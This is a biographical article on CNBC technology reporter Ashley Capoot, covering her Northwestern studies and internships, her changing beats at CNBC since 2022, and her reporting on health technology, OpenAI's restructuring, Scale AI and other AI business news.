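# Ashley Capoot: career as a CNBC technology reporter

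## Education and journalism before CNBC

Ashley Capoot is a technology reporter at CNBC.com, the website of the American business news channel CNBC. She covers artificial intelligence and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and has held the post since December 2025, according to a short trade press item, *CNBC promotes Capoot to tech reporter* (Roush, 2025). She joined CNBC in July 2022, the month after she graduated from Northwestern University in Illinois.

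CNBC broadcasts business and personal finance news, with live coverage of the financial markets, and also runs podcasts, conferences and subscription services. The media company Comcast owned the channel when Capoot arrived. Its current owner, Versant, separated from Comcast on 2 January 2026 and became a public company, according to Versant's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

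Most of what is public about Capoot's early career comes from Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism that publishes short notices of hires, promotions and changes in what reporters cover. Its founder, Chris Roush, was a business journalist for Bloomberg News and Businessweek and later a professor of business journalism at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

The most useful notice is *CNBC.com adds three to its staff* (Roush, 2022), which reproduces a memo that Jeff McCracken, then managing editor of CNBC.com, sent to the newsroom on 22 December 2022. The memo is CNBC's own account of Capoot, though it was written to welcome her rather than to document her career. *Capoot joins CNBC as a full time reporter*, an undated Talking Biz News notice from about September 2022, gives a shorter biography. *CNBC promotes Capoot to reporter* (Roush, February 2025) and *CNBC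 reporter Capoot adding AI coverage* (Roush, May 2025) repeat that biography almost word for word, so the three notices count as one source.

### Northwestern and the internships

Capoot graduated in June 2022 with a degree in journalism and international studies, according to the memo Roush published. In December 2025, Roush listed the same two majors and added that she graduated with honors, a detail absent from the earlier notices. The shorter biography lists only a bachelor's degree in journalism, apparently for brevity.

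As a student, she held editorial roles at STITCH, a fashion and multimedia magazine that Northwestern students have funded and produced since 2006. She also reported for the student paper, whose name does not appear in the notices.

McCracken listed three internships, at the Chicago Tribune, NBC News and the TODAY show. The shorter biography lists only the first two, possibly because it counts TODAY, NBC's morning programme, under NBC News. Comcast owned both NBC News and CNBC in those years, so Capoot had worked for a sister newsroom of CNBC before joining it. Neither McCracken nor Roush gave dates or duties for the internships, or connected her student work with business or technology, the fields she went on to cover.

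### The Medill Investigative Lab

McCracken wrote that Capoot took part in "the Medill Investigative Lab at The Washington Post". The lab is part of Medill, Northwestern's journalism school, and is linked to the Post through Debbie Cenziper, who oversees the lab and also writes for the newspaper. Undergraduates and graduate students report investigative stories with her at Medill's Washington campus. The shorter biography does not mention the lab, but it says Capoot investigated immigration policy in a "selective partnership" with the Post, which was very probably the same work.

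The lab began an immigration project in January 2021, the month Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as president. According to the Medill Investigative Lab's *Undocumented in America*, the team wanted to know what lasting effect Trump's immigration policies would have, and whether Biden's administration would quickly change or drop them. The reporters started with the 287(g) programme, under which local sheriffs help enforce federal immigration law by questioning and detaining undocumented immigrants in county jails. They examined hundreds of records, including lawsuits and emails between sheriffs and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The records also included letters from advocacy groups warning that a programme meant for violent criminals was also catching low-level offenders, often after traffic stops. The team then visited Georgia and Maryland. In *Agreements between county sheriffs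 and U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, Muller reported the fears of immigrants there and the sheriffs' argument that the programme had led to the capture of dangerous criminals. In a companion article, Muller and three co-authors reported that the number of participating agencies rose from 35 in January 2017 to 150 in September 2020. The Post published its own story from the project on 23 November 2021. In that story, *Under Trump, ICE aggressively recruited sheriffs as partners*, Cenziper, Muller and colleagues (2021) used ICE data to show that the programme brought an average of more than 680 immigrants a month into ICE custody in Trump's first year, up from about 300 a month in 2016.

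Capoot probably worked on this project, but that is not established. The lab, the subject and the newspaper all fit, and she was still a student at Northwestern when the project ran. But the lab's introduction to the project does not name her, and neither does the Post byline, which lists Cenziper, Madison Muller, Monique Beals, Rebecca Holland and Andrew Ba Tran. The companion article credits another contributor, Irene Chang, below its byline, but does not mention Capoot. She may have done research or reporting without getting a byline, or worked on another immigration story for the lab.

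## Roles and beats at CNBC since 2022

At CNBC, Capoot has moved from covering general technology news to health technology and then to artificial intelligence. The table lists her titles and beats in order. Talking Biz News is the source for every row except September 2025, which comes from Capoot's (2025) Bluesky post announcing the change. The July 2022 and September 2025 dates are when she started those jobs. The other dates are when the jobs were announced, so she may have started some of them earlier.

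| Date | Title | Beat |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Digital associate | Rotation through the digital newsroom |
| About September 2022 | Reporter, full-time | Technology and weekend news |
| December 2022 | Associate reporter | Technology and general news |
| February 2025 | Reporter | Health technology and breaking technology news |
| May 2025 | Health technology reporter | AI added, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
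| September 2025 | AI reporter | AI |
| December 2025 | Technology reporter | AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Breaking news

Capoot started at CNBC in a programme that rotates new journalists through its digital newsroom, and left it for a full-time job after about two months. Talking Biz News called her a reporter on the "tech and weekend news team", while McCracken's December 2022 memo, which Roush published, called her an associate reporter. These were probably the same job, since McCracken wrote that she had gone from the summer rotation to a full-time reporting role and mentioned no post in between. "Associate reporter" is more likely to be the formal title, because McCracken ran the newsroom.

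A breaking news reporter covers resignations, lawsuits, product launches and share price moves as they happen, at whichever company is in the news. McCracken said Capoot's work included covering the latest changes at Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought two months earlier, and big moves in the shares of Meta, Facebook's owner.

In this job, Capoot wrote about OpenAI long before she had an AI beat. On 23 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC published her story on Microsoft's new multibillion-dollar investment in the company, which Bloomberg put at $10 billion.

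### Health technology

In February 2025, Roush reported that CNBC had promoted Capoot to reporter, covering health technology and breaking technology news. Health technology includes companies that sell medical software or online care, and the health businesses of large technology groups such as Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent.

Capoot's Bluesky posts from May to September 2025 give the best picture of what she wrote on this beat, though they cover only the stories she chose to promote. Some were market news, such as the stock market debut of Omada Health, which treats chronic conditions remotely. In late May the company was aiming for a market value of up to $1.1 billion, and on 5 June it priced its shares at $19, in the middle of the expected range, to raise $150 million. In August she reported that Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of Musk's social network X, was taking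 over the digital health company eMed. Capoot had covered Yaccarino's departure from X as breaking news a month earlier.

In June, Capoot and her colleague Annie Palmer reported that Amazon was reorganising its health business into six divisions after several executives had left. In August, Capoot published a profile of Judy Faulkner, the 82-year-old founder of Epic Systems, based on what Capoot called a rare interview. Epic makes software for health care providers, and Faulkner had run it for 46 years under rules that included never going public and never buying another company. The profile also covered her succession plan.

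On 11 September Capoot reported on a lawsuit against Verily, Alphabet's health technology subsidiary. A former executive alleged that Verily had used the health data of more than 25,000 patients without authorisation in research, marketing campaigns, press releases and conferences. According to the lawsuit, this repeatedly broke HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and Verily covered it up. CNBC's headline attributed the claims to the whistleblower. Capoot described both the Verily and Amazon stories as scoops.

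### The move to AI

CNBC added AI to Capoot's health technology beat in May 2025. Roush reported that Capoot would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and other major companies.

For the next few months she covered both subjects. In June she and a colleague reported that the discussion site Reddit was suing Anthropic for breach of contract and unfair competition. In July she covered two cases of large companies hiring away the leaders of AI startups. Meta hired Daniel Gross, who had been running Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, replaced him as chief executive. Google hired the chief executive of the coding company Windsurf, and days later the startup Cognition bought Windsurf. In August she reported the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model. On 11 September she published stories on both subjects, first the Verily story and then one about OpenAI's corporate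 structure.

Four days later, on 15 September, Capoot wrote that it was her "first official day" as CNBC's AI reporter and that she would be spending more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 15 December, Roush reported her promotion to technology reporter covering AI. CNBC may have changed her beat in September and her title in December, or the announcement may have come late.

Her title before the promotion is also uncertain, and nothing CNBC or Capoot has published settles it. In February 2025, Roush called her new post a reporter position, but in December Roush wrote that she had most recently been an associate reporter on the same beat, health care technology and breaking news. She may have started the beat in February while still an associate reporter. Or the December account may be based on an outdated biography, which would also explain why it omits the AI coverage she added in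 May.

Her AI coverage is largely about business. Her first long story after the September move, published on 28 September, examined OpenAI's agreements for computing infrastructure, each worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and analysts' emerging worries about them. In October she reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would give Claude to more than 470,000 employees, then Anthropic's largest deployment at a business customer. She also covered the launch of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Later that month she reported that AI spending was lifting economic growth and share prices while retail, travel and construction businesses struggled with high costs and cautious consumers.

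For a story on Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, Capoot tried the product herself. Users were posting clips of well-known brands and cartoon characters, which raised copyright questions. CNBC saw videos of characters from shows such as *SpongeBob SquarePants* and then generated other familiar characters itself, so the story did not rely only on other users' clips.

On 20 November Capoot posted that she was looking forward to her first NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and invited researchers and engineers to meet her there. The post does not establish whether she attended.

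### OpenAI's restructuring

Capoot has often written about Microsoft because of its ties to OpenAI, although none of the announcements about her beat mention Microsoft. Her most important story on the two companies in 2025 was "OpenAI completes restructure, solidifying Microsoft as a major shareholder", which CNBC published on 28 October.

The restructuring changed an arrangement from OpenAI's early years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In return for the computing power, Microsoft received extensive rights over OpenAI's work, and the agreement limited how OpenAI could raise capital, Fortune reported. That limit became a serious problem as OpenAI needed more money.

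Capoot reported on 11 September, at an earlier stage of the negotiations, that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership. OpenAI said its nonprofit parent would continue to oversee the company and would own a stake worth more than $100 billion.

The final deal turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth around $135 billion. Fortune set out what each side gained:

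- Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. This included any artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, for AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first. It gave up any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.
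- OpenAI gained more freedom to raise capital and was no longer tied to Microsoft as its only cloud provider, but it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The plan also had to get past the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court, after winning concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

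The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* credits CNBC for the size of Microsoft's stake, without naming Capoot. The credit shows that the AI news site relied on CNBC's coverage, but not that CNBC had a scoop, because OpenAI and Microsoft had announced the deal jointly and other outlets reported the same number. The two companies loosened their partnership again in April 2026.

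### The Scale AI interview

On 4 November 2025, CNBC published Capoot's interview with Dennis Cinelli, the chief financial officer of Scale AI. Capoot described the story as an exclusive and said it was Cinelli's first interview since he joined the company in 2022.

Scale built its business on labelling text, images and other data that developers use to train AI models. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in the company in a deal worth about $14 billion and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer. Scale's other customers then had to decide whether to keep working with a supplier part-owned by a competitor. Days after the investment, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale. In July Capoot reported that Scale was cutting 14% of its staff.

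Scale's managers had started to answer the doubts before Cinelli spoke to CNBC. In September the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, gave his first public interview since taking over. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports his argument that the company was still growing and was expanding from data labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government. Cinelli similarly insisted to Capoot that Scale was not a "zombie company". CNBC used the phrase in its headline but did not simply adopt his view, since the headline also called the months since the Meta deal "rocky".

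Later news about Scale mostly supports the finance chief's claim that the company is healthy, though he had an obvious interest in making it. Heath (2026) reported in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that the company's 2025 revenue was its highest ever. Sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and Scale had signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. Scale was still trying to change its image in May 2026, when Droege told Axios (2026) that AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, the military and government. According to Axios, he wanted to show that Scale was more than a data annotation company.

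### Work in 2026

Capoot has continued to cover OpenAI since her promotion. In her first story on the company in 2026, which drew on both of her recent beats, she reported on 12 January that OpenAI was buying Torch, a health care technology startup, for $60 million. CNBC attributed the price to an unnamed source.

In February, she and Kate Rooney reported that OpenAI had told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The same month, Capoot, Rooney and Palmer reported that OpenAI's models could help power Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, as part of an investment deal between the two companies. In June, Capoot and Rooney reported that the Trump administration and OpenAI were discussing a possible government stake in the company. Later that month, Capoot covered OpenAI's agreement to buy Ona, whose technology would support OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

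The December 2025 promotion is the latest public evidence of her title. In her latest known story on the beat, published by CNBC on 31 August 2026, she reported that OpenAI's advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue.
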